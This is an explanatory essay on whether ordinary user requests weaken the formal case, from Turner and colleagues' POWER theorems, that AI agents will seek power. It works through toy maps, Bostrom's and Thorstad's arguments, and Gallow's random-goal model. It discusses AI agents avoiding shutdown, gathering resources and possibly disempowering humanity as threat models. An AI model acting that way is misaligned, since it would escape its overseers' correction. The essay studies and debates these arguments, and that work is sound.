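# Do realistic user requests weaken the case that AI agents will seek power?

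## The argument about power-seeking and the objection from ordinary requests

Instrumental convergence is the idea that agents with very different aims would want many of the same means. Staying in operation, having money or computing power, and keeping options open help with almost any task, so a capable AI agent might pursue them whatever its task is. Researchers who worry about catastrophic risks from advanced AI rely on this idea, because an agent that gathers power for a harmless-looking task could end up competing with people for it. In a standard example, the computer scientist Marvin Minsky imagined a machine that turns the whole planet into computing hardware to prove a mathematical conjecture. Turner (2022), in *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence*, wrote that there is nothing special about this example, and predicted that most possible formal objectives would push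 a highly intelligent AI towards taking over the world.

"Most possible objectives" refers to an enormous set, and people who use AI systems ask for only a small fraction of it, such as a summary, a bug fix, or a plan for a weekend in Lisbon. People disagree about how much that matters, and the disagreement depends on a few terms from reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which systems learn from numerical rewards.

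### States, rewards and optimal value

An agent here is anything that chooses actions based on a goal. In the formal work, the agent acts in a simplified world of separate situations, called states. Each action takes it from one state to another, sometimes partly by chance. A policy is a rule that specifies what the agent does in every state. A reward function gives each state a number. In this debate it represents a goal, and states that serve the goal better get higher numbers.

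*Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (Turner, Smith and colleagues, 2021) uses a small map. The agent starts at a point with three possible moves. It can switch off permanently, enter a room on the left, or enter a room on the right, and it cannot leave either room. The right-hand room has an upper and a lower corner, and the agent can settle in either. The left-hand room also has two corners, but the agent can settle in only one and must leave the other each time it enters it.

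The agent now has a goal that gives it a reward of 1 for each step it spends in the upper right corner and 0 for every other step. Each step of delay multiplies a reward's value by a discount rate, γ. If γ is one half, a reward one step away counts for half, a reward two steps away for a quarter, and so on. An agent that passes through states s₀, s₁, s₂, … therefore collects a discounted reward of R(s₀) + γR(s₁) + γ²R(s₂) + …, where R is the reward function. Going straight to the corner earns 0 at the start, 0 at the entrance to the room, and then ¼ + ⅛ + …, for a total of ½, while switching off earns 0. No policy earns more than ½, so that is the optimal value of the starting point under this goal, meaning the most discounted reward an agent can collect from there.

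If the 1 moves from the corner to the switched-off state, the best move reverses, even though the map is the same. Switching off at once now earns ½ + ¼ + ⅛ + …, or 1 in total, and both rooms earn nothing. Predicting what agents in general will do here therefore requires deciding which goals to count and how heavily to weigh them. Those weights are the goal distribution. Formal power, the central quantity in the mathematical argument, is optimal value averaged over a goal distribution, with corrections for the starting state and for discounting.

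### Bostrom's thesis and the two claims inside it

The best-known statement of instrumental convergence, Bostrom's (2012) *The Superintelligent Will*, is older than this mathematics. It argues that attaining any of several things would raise an agent's chances of realizing its goal "for a wide range of final goals and a wide range of situations", and infers that many intelligent agents are likely to pursue them. It discusses five: self-preservation, keeping one's final goals intact, cognitive enhancement, better technology and more resources. Power is not listed by name, but Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, points out that many if not all such goals fit under it, since an agent that survives has at least some power to pursue its ends and a destroyed one has none.

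Bostrom was writing mainly about a hypothetical superintelligence, and he qualified his argument for less capable agents. He thought that agents without the technology to gather resources easily may often find that getting more is not worth the effort.

Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, argues that Bostrom's sentence contains two claims and an inference from one to the other. The first, Goal Realization, is that certain things would help with a wide range of goals. The second, Goal Pursuit, is that a wide range of intelligent agents would be likely to pursue those things. Inferring the second from the first requires a further premise about what else the agent cares about and what it would sacrifice. For example, money would help Thorstad with many of his goals, but he would not rob a bank tomorrow even if he could get away with it, because he also values other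 people's welfare, fairness and the rule of law. Goal Pursuit also doesn't specify how much of these things agents would seek. Many people want a salary, but very few want to take over the world. Thorstad therefore adds a stronger claim, Catastrophic Goal Pursuit, which is that agents would seek power to a degree that would permanently disempower humanity if they succeeded. He thinks the case for catastrophe requires this stronger claim.

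An agent might not seek power because it has scruples, like those against robbing a bank in Thorstad's example, or because its task gives it no reason to. Even an agent with no scruples would have no reason to rob a bank if its task were to correct the spelling in a letter.

### The objection in two premises

The objection from ordinary requests builds on that thought and has two premises that people easily confuse. The clustering premise is that users' requests resemble one another and fill only a small part of the space of possible goals. The modesty premise is that most of these requests need few resources, so having more would add little to the result.

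Clustering and modesty undermine different parts of the power-seeking argument. Clustering blocks the step from "most possible goals" to the agents that people will meet. Modesty is a more fundamental objection, because it denies Goal Realization for the goals that come up. If a laptop can correct a letter as well as a data centre can, having the data centre does not help the agent achieve that goal.

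Turner and colleagues anticipated part of this objection. Their theorems compare different versions of a reward function by counting each version equally, and a footnote grants that people may be likelier to specify some versions than others. In their discussion, they add that designers usually try to specify a good reward function, but that it may still be hard to find ones that do not encourage bad power-seeking. These points concern which goals are likely and do not address the separate question of how much an ordinary goal gains from extra resources.

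Either premise can be true when the other is false. If every user asked an agent to make them money, the requests would be nearly identical, but more capital, computing power and influence would help with all of them. We could predict more confidently that this agent would seek resources than that an agent with a randomly drawn goal would, because we would already know what it was trying to do. If users instead asked for a sonnet in Portuguese, the name of a moth, a ruling on a point of cricket law and a recipe in metric units, the requests would vary widely, but an agent could fulfill them all with the resources it already had.

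Evidence for one premise is therefore weak evidence for the other. A survey which found that nine in ten conversations fell under a handful of headings would support clustering, but it would not show whether the work under those headings could use a very large amount of money. The objection depends more on modesty, but clustering also helps. If tomorrow's requests will look like today's, an agent can prepare for a known kind of job, so it has less need for option value, which is the benefit of keeping choices open when it doesn't know which one it will need.

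A defender of the power-seeking argument can reply that a few ambitious requests may be worth so much that they account for most of the expected value. An agent can fulfill these requests much better if it has far more resources than ordinary requests need. If it has to prepare before it knows what it will be asked, it could then have reason to gather extra resources, even though almost none of the requests it receives would benefit from them.

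### Three things a goal distribution can stand for

Both the objection and the reply appeal to weights on goals, and it is easy to miss that they are weighing different things.

The weights can express an outsider's uncertainty about one agent whose goal is fixed. For example, someone about to deploy a system may not know its goal and so assign a probability to each candidate. Turner and colleagues mostly use this interpretation, referring to "our prior beliefs about the agent's reward function", though they note that their results also hold when the goal is known. Tarsney formalizes the uncertainty by drawing the agent's values at random from a distribution in which any assignment of values to outcomes is exactly as likely as the same values shuffled among the outcomes. No assignment is ruled out in advance, except that agents indifferent between all outcomes have probability zero. The agent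 itself knows its own values, and Tarsney assumes it is certain that they will not change.

Clustering is an objection to the shuffling when the weights are of this kind. Someone who knows that an agent prepares tax returns for the public will not think it as likely to value a wrong return as a correct one. Thorstad makes a related objection with the example of a pedestrian who could help an old lady across the street, or could rob, blackmail or murder her. Lengthening the list of crimes does little to make the pedestrian more likely to commit one. Bostrom had allowed for this sort of knowledge. He listed convergent reasons as one way to predict what a superintelligence will do and design competence as another, which means predicting from who built the agent and what goals they meant it to have. The convergence argument relies on ignorance of the agent's goals, and there is less of that ignorance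 if the designers succeed.

The objection instead weights tasks by how often users request them. These weights need not represent anyone's uncertainty, because each agent knows its instruction and acts on it. They record how many agents received each instruction, so the result is the proportion of jobs in which seeking resources is the best policy. Usage logs can help estimate that proportion, which is a real advantage over reasoning from ignorance. But the distribution of requests can stand in for the distribution of goals only if agents adopt the requests as their goals. Turner sketches a future in which they do not. Developers reward agents for completing tasks, and the agents come out of training with objectives of their own, such as staying alive and gaining resources, because those objectives had raised task performance. In that case, we could not infer the agents' goals from the distribution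 of requests.

Finally, the weights can be the agent's own forecast of what it will be asked. Only in this case does the reply explain the agent's choices. To see the difference on the map, suppose nine in ten users want the agent switched off and one in ten wants it in the upper right corner. If each agent hears its request before it moves, nine in ten switch off and one in ten goes right. Making the corner a hundred times more rewarding doesn't change this, because the agents that switch off have no interest in the corner.

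If the agent has to make its first move before the request arrives, the original rewards give switching off an expected value of 0.9 × 1 = 0.9 and going right an expected value of 0.1 × ½ = 0.05. Every agent therefore switches off, including the one whose user wanted the corner. If the corner's reward rises from 1 to 100, and users' rewards are assumed to share a common scale, going right is worth 0.1 × 50 = 5. Every agent then goes right, although nine in ten users wanted it to switch off. Going right has the higher expected value once the corner's reward exceeds 18. Rare requests can therefore determine what most agents do, but only when the agent has to act on a prediction of the request.

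In *Formalizing the Problem of Side Effect Regularization*, Turner, Saxena and Tadepalli (2022) model the general case, in which a human knows the true reward function but reveals it only later, and until then the agent has only probabilities. They prove that the best policy trades off the reward the agent can expect in the meantime, averaged over the candidate goals, against the formal power it will have when the human reveals the true one. Their everyday examples are an Uber driver with no passenger, who heads for a spot within easy reach of many likely customers, and an empty restaurant that gets ready for a range of orders. Both prepare for probable customers, so request frequencies are useful for forecasting, though having a forecast to act on is different from having a request.

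The forecast can also affect how an agent behaves during an unrelated task. In *Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks*, Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2020) tried to prevent side effects, such as breaking a vase while crossing a room, by rewarding agents for remaining able to complete possible future tasks. But if a person nearby is eating, later tasks that involve the food will become impossible, so this reward gives the agent an incentive to take the food away. The researchers removed the incentive, in deterministic settings, by ignoring future tasks that would have become impossible anyway if the agent had followed a default course, such as doing nothing. Their forecast gave equal weight to every possible goal state, which makes it very different from a forecast of realistic requests. The example therefore shows that a forecast can give an agent an incentive to take resources,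 but not whether a realistic one would.

The reply also depends on the agent caring about later tasks. Krakovna and colleagues had to write that concern into the reward, and it is built into the model with the delayed goal. An agent whose only goal is to finish the current letter has no reason to prepare for the next user, however ambitious that user's request may be.

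## Formal power: how well an agent does on average across goals

On the small map in the previous section, the best move changed with the goal. Comparing how much power different places on a map give an agent therefore requires a number that does not depend on a single goal. Turner and colleagues view power as the ability to achieve a range of goals, so they average optimal value over a distribution of goals.

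### The definition, part by part

For a state s and a discount rate γ between 0 and 1, formal power is

POWER(s, γ) = (1 − γ)/γ × E[V*(s, γ) − R(s)]

where R is a reward function from the goal distribution, V*(s, γ) is the optimal value of s under R, and E is the average over the distribution.

The formula takes the value of the best policy for each goal, then averages those values across goals. The agent therefore never has to guess its goal or compromise between several. Formal power measures how well an agent could do on average from a state if it knew its goal, but it does not by itself predict where the agent will go.

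R(s) is the reward for the state the agent is already in. The agent collects it whatever it does next, so it doesn't reflect control over the future. Without subtracting R(s), a state could look powerful just because many goals reward being there.

The factor in front corrects for discounting, which puts formal power on the same scale as the reward for a single step. A reward of 1 at every step adds up to 1/(1 − γ), which is 2 when γ is one half, 100 when γ is 0.99, and grows without limit as γ approaches 1. Multiplying by 1 − γ removes that growth, and dividing by γ makes up for the fact that the remaining rewards start one step late. An agent that earns 1 at every step has a formal power of 1 at any discount rate: (2 − 1) × 1 when γ is one half, and (100 − 1) × 0.01/0.99 when γ is 0.99.

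Turner and colleagues also require the goal distribution to have bounded support, so all its rewards lie between two fixed limits. Otherwise the average may not exist. Suppose one user in two makes a request worth 2, one in four makes a request worth 4, one in eight makes a request worth 8, and so on forever. Each kind of request adds 1 to the average, so the average is infinite. This matters because the reply to the objection relies on rare requests with very high rewards. Someone making the reply can choose any finite reward for those requests, but can't let rewards rise without limit.

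In this terminology, one action seeks more power than another when the states it leads to have at least as much formal power on average. The comparison is relative, so a difference of one millionth is enough. Thorstad is concerned with catastrophic power-seeking, which is far more than this definition requires.

### Uniform rewards on the small map

To get numbers from the formula, Turner and colleagues give each state an independent reward, with every value between 0 and 1 equally likely.

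An agent that has switched off can only stay where it is and collect that state's reward forever. That reward averages ½ across goals, so the state's formal power is ½.

In the lower corner of the right-hand room, the agent can stay or cross to the upper corner and settle there. It picks whichever corner has the higher reward. The chance that two independent rewards are both below some number x is x², so the larger one averages ⅔, which is the lower corner's formal power.

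The left-hand room's formal power falls in between. The agent can stay in only one of the room's corners, so if the other corner has the higher reward, the agent can collect that reward only every second step. The formal power of the corner where it can stay is (⅔ + γ/2)/(1 + γ), or about 0.61 when γ is one half.

By the same reasoning, if an agent can reach any of n lasting outcomes in one step, the reward of the best one averages n/(n + 1). A second option raises formal power from 0.50 to 0.67, but going from ten options to a thousand only raises it from 0.91 to 0.999. Turner shows that when rewards are drawn independently from the same distribution, a state's formal power is never below the average reward, and it equals that average if the state has only one possible future. It also can't exceed the average of the highest reward anywhere on the map. Since rewards here lie between 0 and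 1, that limit is at most 1, and this distribution can't represent a request worth thousands of times more than an ordinary one.

### Changing the goal distribution

Turner and colleagues point out that "POWER is sensitive to choice of distribution", and they give extreme examples. If the distribution puts all its weight on the goal that assigns a reward of 1 to being switched off and 0 to everything else, the switched-off state has a formal power of 1, the highest possible, and both rooms have 0. By the definition above, an agent that shuts itself down would then be seeking power.

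Smaller changes to the goal distribution have limited effects on formal power. Turner proves that, for rewards between 0 and 1, a state's formal power under two goal distributions differs by at most their total variation distance, which is the largest difference between the probabilities they assign to any set of goals. If two people disagree only about whether 1 request in 1,000 or 1 in 100 is ambitious, the distance between their distributions is at most 0.009, so their figures for any state's formal power differ by at most 0.009.

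This guarantee doesn't let us extend results from uniform rewards to real requests. A finite list of actual requests has probability zero under the uniform distribution and probability one under the request distribution, so the distance between the two distributions is 1, the maximum. We therefore can't infer anything about formal power under realistic requests from the values of ½ and ⅔. If a ranking still holds under realistic requests, it must be for some reason other than closeness to the uniform case.

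### Lean and Stocked

In a simple example, an agent could be in one of two states, Lean or Stocked. In Lean, it has a laptop and a small budget. In Stocked, it also has a data centre and a large fund. Most of its users make ordinary requests, such as correcting a letter, which it can fulfil from either state. A fraction p of them make an ambitious request, such as finding a treatment for a rare disease, which it can fulfil only from Stocked.

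Under each goal, the agent earns a reward for every step it spends in the outcome the user asked for, and nothing anywhere else. The reward is 1 for an ordinary request and v for an ambitious one. Every outcome the agent can reach is one step away and lasts, so the corrections in the formula cancel out, and the formal power of a state under a single goal is the reward of the best outcome the agent can reach.

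| | Share of requests | From Lean | From Stocked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary request | 1 − p | 1 | 1 |
| Ambitious request | p | 0 | v |
| Formal power | | 1 − p | 1 − p + pv |

The bottom row weights each kind of request by its share. This is valid because, as Turner proves, a state's formal power under a mixture of goal distributions is the average of its formal power under each distribution, weighted by the same shares.

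The gap between the states is pv. If 1 request in 1,000 is ambitious and v is 1, Lean has a formal power of 0.999 and Stocked has 1. If v is 1,000, Lean still has 0.999 but Stocked has 1.999. A high v also makes the gap more sensitive to p. With v at 1,000, increasing p from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100 raises Stocked's formal power from 1.999 to 10.99.

The gap is pv whether users all want the same letter corrected or want ten thousand unrelated small things, so the clustering premise, that requests resemble one another, makes no difference to this comparison. The modesty premise does matter, because it is the reason both columns of the first row contain a 1. If a data centre improved each ordinary result by a small amount g, the gap would be (1 − p)g + pv, which is the average resource gain across all requests. With g at 0.01 and p at 1 in 1,000, ordinary requests would contribute more to the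 gap than ambitious ones unless v was above about 10.

### When the ranking can reverse

As long as some requests are ambitious and v is positive, Stocked has more formal power than Lean. Even if usage data showed that only one request in a million was ambitious, and that it was worth no more than a corrected letter, the gap would be one millionth and would still favour Stocked. The agent can do everything from Stocked that it can do from Lean, so its best option from Stocked can't be worse.

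Turner proves a general version for agents that don't discount the future. If an agent in one state can be sure of eventually reaching another, the first state has at least as much formal power as the second under every bounded goal distribution. Stocked meets this condition if the agent can always give its extra resources away and end up in Lean. A chance of reaching the second state isn't enough, because an agent facing a coin toss between a good state and a bad one has formal power halfway between the two.

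The same theorem can also work against the power-seeking argument. If the agent can also be sure of getting from Lean to Stocked, each state has at least as much formal power as the other, so they are equal. A patient agent that can always get a data centre later loses nothing by not having one now. With discounting, it loses value only because of the delay. If the agent can get from Lean to Stocked in one step, it receives the ambitious outcome one step late, and the gap shrinks from pv to pv(1 − γ). For p at 1 in 1,000, v at 1,000 and γ at 0.99, the gap falls from 1 to 0.01. The gap is the full pv only if an agent in Lean can never get to Stocked.

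The ranking is less certain when each state offers options the other lacks. Suppose a fraction q of all requests come from users who want something only a small, simple agent can provide, such as help from a system with no access to outside funds. Stocked then loses q and gains pv, so it has more formal power only if pv is greater than q. If q is 1 in 100 and p is 1 in 1,000, v has to exceed 10. The ranking now depends on the goal distribution, as it did in the comparison between the switched-off state and the two rooms.

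We need evidence to tell how often real resources add options without removing any, and how much an agent would give up to get them. Formal power leaves out what the agent gives up, because it compares having the resources with not having them as if the agent were already in one state or the other.

Optimal value also assumes that the agent finds the best policy available, which Turner and colleagues acknowledge can give odd results. A reader of their paper could follow a policy that picks the winning lottery ticket, but it would be strange to say that the reader has the power to win the lottery. They also describe a fork where the left path leads to two easily found outcomes and the right path leads to three, two of which each require one particular action out of an astronomically large number. With uniform rewards and a patient agent, formal power is ⅔ on the left and ¾ on the right. But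 an agent that hasn't found the two hidden actions can reach only one outcome on the right, so the right path's average value to that agent is ½.

Turner and colleagues therefore define a second version of formal power, which replaces the best policy with the best one the agent knows. In the example, v would then be what the agent could achieve in practice with a data centre, which could be close to zero if the agent has no idea how to find a treatment.

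### The mean and the count

Formal power is an average of values. Optimality probability, the paper's other main quantity, is the probability that an action is optimal for a goal drawn from the goal distribution. It doesn't depend on how much better that action is than the alternative. Turner and colleagues compare formal power to a mean and optimality probability to a median.

Suppose the agent has to choose between Lean and Stocked, and Stocked takes slightly longer to reach. Lean is then the best choice for every ordinary request, because the agent delivers the same result sooner, and Stocked is the best choice for every ambitious request. With p at 1 in 1,000, the optimality probability is 99.9% for Lean and 0.1% for Stocked. Raising v from 1,000 to a million doesn't change these probabilities, but it raises the formal power of Stocked from about 2 to about 1,001.

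Formal power and the probability of being optimal can also disagree when no request is worth more than the others. Turner and colleagues prove this with a small map, uniform independent rewards and an agent that doesn't discount future rewards. Going north leads to a state with more formal power than going north-east does (¾ versus ⅔), but north is less likely to be optimal (⅓ versus ⅔).

A simple map produces these numbers. From a junction, the agent can go north to a hill town or north-east to a market town. In the hill town it can stay or go on to the market town, and in the market town it can stay or go on to a port and stay there. No road leads back uphill. From the hill town the agent can settle in any of the three places, and the best of three uniform rewards averages ¾. From the market town it can settle in only two, and the best of two averages ⅔. Each of the three places is equally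 likely to be the best. If the hill town is best, the agent should go north. Otherwise it should go north-east, because going north wastes a step in a worse place.

Turner gave a similar example in an interview on the podcast AXRP. Someone can teleport anywhere on Earth except one location, and they could spend an extra step on an upgrade that lets them reach that location too. The upgrade gives them more power, but for most goals the best plan is to skip it, because they can already reach the place they want to go.

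According to the objection from ordinary requests, if nearly all requests are modest and extra resources take any effort to get, then gathering them is the wrong policy for nearly all requests, however valuable they are for the rest. The reply is about the average value of extra resources across all requests, pv, which can be large even if the share of requests that benefit (p) is small, because the value for those requests (v) can be large. Both claims can be true of the same agent and the same users, for example when p is 1 in 1,000 and v is a million. The number of requests that benefit is then relevant to agents that already know their request, while the average matters to an agent that has to prepare for a request it hasn't yet received.

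The mean also requires knowing how large each goal's rewards are, which the count doesn't. Multiplying all of an agent's rewards by a thousand leaves its best policy unchanged, so nobody can infer v from what an agent does with an ambitious request. Someone has to decide how much a treatment for a disease is worth compared with a corrected letter, and formal power depends on that decision. Turner shows that rescaling all goals together changes formal power in proportion but leaves optimality probability the same.

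The count also has a weakness, which affects the clustering premise. Turner compares a goal that gives a tiny reward for being in one state with a goal that gives the same reward for being in another. The rewards are almost identical and formal power hardly differs, but staying in the first state is certain to be optimal under the first goal and certain not to be under the second. Two very similar requests can call for opposite actions, so finding that users' requests resemble one another would not show that the same policy is best for all of them.

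### How finely to describe the world

To assign independent rewards to states, a modeller must first list the states, and there is more than one way to do that. A critic posting as ofer in an online forum argued that this makes formal power depend on arbitrary choices. Turner quoted the argument in *MDP models are determined by the agent architecture and the environmental dynamics*. An MDP, or Markov decision process, is a simplified world of states and actions.

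The critic's example was a student who writes about every action in a blog that no one reads. If the blog is part of the state, two routes to the same classroom end in different states because the posts differ, so routes that split never rejoin. If the student also always has the same number of actions to choose from, the map becomes a tree that branches in the same way everywhere. With independent rewards, every state then has the same formal power, so a student who has lost all their money has as much as one who has just won a scholarship. The critic concluded that formal power matches the ordinary idea of power only with a well-chosen goal distribution. He did not consider the blog a trick, since a state that recorded the position of every atom would have the same effect.

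Turner's main answer was that the modeller can't choose the states freely, because the model is determined by how the agent encodes its observations and actions and how the world responds. He also pointed out that a log of this kind is unlike anything in a normal environment, because it keeps recording the agent's choices even after the agent is destroyed. A dead agent's choices no longer affect what a security camera records, so with a camera the usual reasons for staying alive apply. The critic accepted that formal power should track influence in settings where an agent can lose its ability to affect the world, but thought one could still imagine a log that detected the choices of an agent sealed in a box.

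They agreed on the calculation itself. With independent rewards on such a tree, formal power is the same everywhere, and Turner accepted that most goals of this kind favour no particular action. On AXRP, he explained that if a goal can assign any value to any complete history of actions and observations, as many goals favour going left as going right. If goals can depend only on what the agent observes, he expects strong instrumental convergence. He argued in defence that the uniform distribution on the tree is a different set of goals from the uniform distribution on the original map. If the original goals are carried over to the tree, so that none of them depends on the blog, the optimality probabilities are the same as on the original map, and the agent still tends to avoid shutdown.

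This defence works, but accepting it means granting much of the critic's point. The result survives because the goals ignore the blog, and choosing to ignore it is a judgement about which goals are realistic. Turner wrote in the discussion that the goals people might want to give an agent are highly structured, and that he expected instrumental convergence for those goals even though it disappears for unstructured ones. Ordinary requests are an extreme case. Someone who wants a letter corrected doesn't care about the blog, the position of the atoms in the desk or almost any other difference between states of the world. Lean and Stocked already reflect this, since each request in the example rewards one outcome and treats all others as equal.

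In the same interview, Turner said he wanted to see research on more realistic ways of specifying goals, such as goals that score the world on a handful of features. His theorems about most goals work by reassigning a goal's rewards to different states, and a goal that depends on a few features may no longer do so afterward. He suspected that environments would often have enough symmetry for the arguments to hold anyway, but said he had basically not thought about it.

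## What the theorems say about most goals

Turner and colleagues make a general claim about power-seeking without having to choose a goal distribution that everyone can accept, even though formal power changes with the distribution. They take any goal distribution, generate every other version of it by reassigning the same rewards to different states, and count how many versions favour the state with more options.

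### Orbits and "most"

The full set of these versions is called the orbit. If a goal gives a reward of 1 in one state and 0 everywhere else, its orbit has one member for each state, because the 1 could go in any state. A distribution over goals also has an orbit, and each member relabels all the goals in the same way. Suppose nine in ten users want a letter corrected and one in ten wants it translated. The orbit then includes a distribution in which nine in ten want it translated and one in ten wants it corrected, another in which nine in ten want it shredded, and so on for every state in the model.

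"Most" has a narrow meaning here. One state has more formal power than another for most distributions if, in every orbit, at least as many members give it strictly more power as give it strictly less. Turner and colleagues compare this to a vote in which each member of the orbit counts once. Their proposition 6.6 shows that a state with more options wins or ties this vote in every orbit.

### The proof on a map with three places

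A cut-down version of the small map shows how the proof works. It has a switched-off state, Off, and the two corners of the right-hand room, Low and High. An agent in Off stays there forever, while an agent in Low can stay or go to High and settle there.

Suppose a goal assigns the rewards 10, 5 and 0 to the three places in some order. Under a single goal, the formal power of Off is its own reward, and the formal power of Low is the higher of the two corner rewards. The orbit has six members.

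| Off's reward | Low's reward | High's reward | Power of Off | Power of Low | More powerful |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 5 | 0 | 10 | 5 | Off |
| 10 | 0 | 5 | 10 | 5 | Off |
| 5 | 10 | 0 | 5 | 10 | Low |
| 0 | 10 | 5 | 0 | 10 | Low |
| 5 | 0 | 10 | 5 | 10 | Low |
| 0 | 5 | 10 | 0 | 10 | Low |

Swapping the rewards of Off and Low turns the first row into the third and the second into the fourth. Each row that favours Off therefore has its own partner that favours Low, and two more rows favour Low.

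The same exchange works for any goal distribution. Let D be a distribution under which Off has more formal power than Low, and let D′ be the version of D after the exchange. Under D′, Low has the rewards that Off had under D, and an agent in Low can always stay there. Low's power under D′ is therefore at least as high as Off's was under D. Meanwhile, Off now has the rewards that Low had. Staying put was only one of the things an agent in Low could do, so Off's power under D′ is no higher than Low's was under D. Putting these together gives

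Low under D′ ≥ Off under D > Low under D ≥ Off under D′.

The ranking has reversed. Two different distributions can't have the same partner, because repeating the exchange restores the original. So at least as many distributions favour Low as favour Off.

Proposition 6.6 applies to any two states where swapping some pairs of states turns every worthwhile option from the first state into an option from the second. An option is worthwhile if it is the single best one for at least one goal. Pacing back and forth between Low and High isn't worthwhile, because settling in the better corner is never worse.

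Turner and colleagues also prove that, for agents that care only about their long-run average reward, it is optimal under most versions of any goal to end up somewhere other than a given final state. They illustrate this with Pac-Man. If the player is about to meet a ghost on the left, going left leads to a single "game over" state, while going right keeps thousands of endings available. Going right is therefore optimal for most reward functions, including ones very different from the game's usual score.

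### What the count leaves open

The theorem guarantees that, in every orbit, at least half the members give the state with more options at least as much power as the other state. That half can include ties. Suppose the world has a thousand states and a goal rewards just one of them. Off has more power when the reward is in Off, Low has more power when it is in Low or High, and both have zero power in the other 997 versions of the goal. Low therefore has at least as much power as Off in 999 of the thousand versions, but its extra options give it more power in only two.

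If every state's reward is drawn independently from the same distribution, relabelling the states changes nothing, so the orbit has only one member and the guarantee applies directly to that member. This is why the uniform rewards in the previous section had to give the room at least as much power as the switched-off state. Relabelling does change the request distribution. For example, exchanging "the letter is corrected" with "the letter is shredded" produces a very different set of users. The actual users correspond to one member of a huge orbit, and the theorem doesn't show whether that member is in the majority that favours power-seeking.

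Turner and colleagues qualify their theorems by granting that "some orbit elements are more empirically likely to be specified" than others, and that "AI designers usually try to specify a good reward function". They reply that good reward functions may still be hard to find. That could be true, but it is a claim about how people choose goals, and the theorems' count of goals doesn't support it.

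The request "fix this bug" corresponds to a goal that gives a reward of 1 to every state in which the bug is gone and the program still works, and 0 to every other state. A user can describe the rewarded states in three words because they have something in common. A typical relabelling gives the 1s to an equally large but arbitrary set of states. That set might include a state where the bug remains and a window is open, one where the program has been deleted, and one where the bug is fixed. Nobody would request this goal, and describing it would take a nearly complete list of the rewarded states.

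Some relabellings do produce realistic requests. Users ask for reports in French and in German, and for bug fixes in many programming languages. But relabelling French as German replaces one request that needs few resources with another. To support a claim about resources, a relabelling would have to turn a request that an agent can fulfil with a laptop into one that requires a data centre, and people would have to make the second request about as often as the first.

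How much the guarantee weakens depends on the relative weights. Suppose a goal that favours Off is never more than c times as likely as its partner after the exchange. Then the goals that favour Low have at least 1/c of the total weight of those that favour Off. Leaving ties aside, the probability that Low has more power is therefore at least 1/(1 + c). This minimum is one half when the weights are equal (c = 1) and about 0.1% when c is 1,000.

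Someone without usage data might instead give more weight to simpler goals, for example by halving a goal's weight for every extra bit needed to describe it. In a world with a thousand states, it takes about 20 bits to specify which two states to exchange, so c is about a million. A preference for simplicity can therefore reduce the guaranteed minimum probability from one half to about one in a million, though the true probability could be much higher. For real requests, there may be no guaranteed minimum, because the relabelled version of a request may be one that nobody ever makes.

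Ordinary requests can still give agents a reason to stay in operation, since an agent switched off halfway through a bug fix won't finish it. But we learn this by examining the request itself, and counting its relabellings adds no further support.

### Could the agent easily have had another goal?

In a related objection, Thorstad calls talk of relabelling "motivationally inert", because an agent acts on the values it has and not on rearranged versions of them.

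His example uses all eight states of the small map. An agent assigns a value of 3 to being switched off, 2 to each corner of the left-hand room, 1 to each corner of the right-hand room and 0 to everything else, so it prefers to switch off. If we swap the 3 with the 1 in a right-hand corner, the agent prefers to go right. It prefers to go left if we instead swap the 3 with the 2 in the left-hand corner where it can settle.

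There are 1,680 ways to assign those eight values to the eight states. For an agent that cares only about its long-run average reward, switching off is the single best choice in 321 of them, about 19%. Yet an agent with the original assignment will switch off every time. The 19% would be relevant only if the agent could easily have ended up with any of the other assignments.

Thorstad thinks this is the most natural reading of the argument, and he rejects it for agents that can learn values and are trained in reasonably well-chosen environments. The weights above help explain why a longer list of crimes doesn't make his helpful pedestrian much more likely to commit one. If n separate exchanges each turn helping into some crime, the odds of a criminal preference are at least n to c. Adding crimes increases n, but this makes little difference if people are enormously more likely to have the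 original values than the exchanged ones.

The objection depends on how reliably training produces the intended values. Thorstad accepts that training goes wrong in small ways, but he doubts that it goes wrong badly enough to cause a catastrophe. He told GPT-4o to imagine being a superintelligent computer whose only aim was to cure cancer quickly, and asked whether it would give everyone tumours to speed up the research. It refused and gave sensible moral reasons. This is some evidence that the model understood what people would object to, but a chat about an imaginary situation is only weak evidence of how a system would act if it had the means.

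He also argues that the count is too easy to reverse. In his Dreamland example, designers replace the single switched-off state with a large network of harmless states, such as counting sheep. The agent can move freely within the network but can never leave it. On the map with three places, the highest of three different rewards falls in the room in two thirds of all arrangements. If ten dream states replace Off, the highest of twelve rewards falls in Dreamland in ten twelfths of arrangements. By the reasoning used to predict that the agent would avoid being switched off, it should now tend to enter Dreamland and stay there.

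Thorstad sees a dilemma for Turner and colleagues. If they accept that agents would enter Dreamland, designers have an easy way to make agents harmless. If they reply that a sophisticated agent would see that the dream states are all much the same, they give up the assumption their count depends on, that rewards can be reassigned freely among states. Turner told the student with the blog that the environment determines the states, but that reply doesn't help here because Thorstad proposes changing the environment.

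The second answer is more believable and also applies to ordinary requests. As with the blog, most differences between states don't matter to the user, so having many extra options may be worth no more than having a few.

Even a successful count wouldn't establish everything the argument for catastrophe needs. Thorstad thinks that predicting an agent will avoid shutdown doesn't explain why it would want to disempower humanity, because avoiding shutdown matters most if the agent is already pursuing something dangerous. Turner and colleagues conjecture, but don't prove, that patient agents would tend to gather resources at others' expense. Thorstad points out that an agent with more power in their sense is better placed to achieve its goals, which could be to benefit humanity, drink green tea or save the whales.

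### Drawing goals at random

We could also draw an agent's goal at random and ask what the agent would probably do, instead of counting relabellings. Gallow does this in *Instrumental Divergence* for Sia, an imaginary superintelligent agent. He assumes that the strength of Sia's desire for each possible world has the same average, is equally likely to be above or below that average by any given amount, and is independent of her desires for other worlds.

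With these assumptions, if Sia makes a single choice between any two acts, she is equally likely to prefer either one, even if one of them is to seize a data centre. This is because every set of desires has an equally likely mirror image, in which each world she valued above the average is below it by the same amount, and vice versa. Her preference between the two acts is reversed in the mirror image.

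This is consistent with the result that most relabellings favour the room over Off, because the two results concern different kinds of choices. Entering the room gives the agent another choice later. Gallow finds a similar bias in sequences of choices. In one of his examples, Sia can take today's prize and end the game, or wait for a different prize tomorrow. If there are five prizes and her desire for each comes from the same distribution, today's prize is the best one time in five, so she waits the other four.

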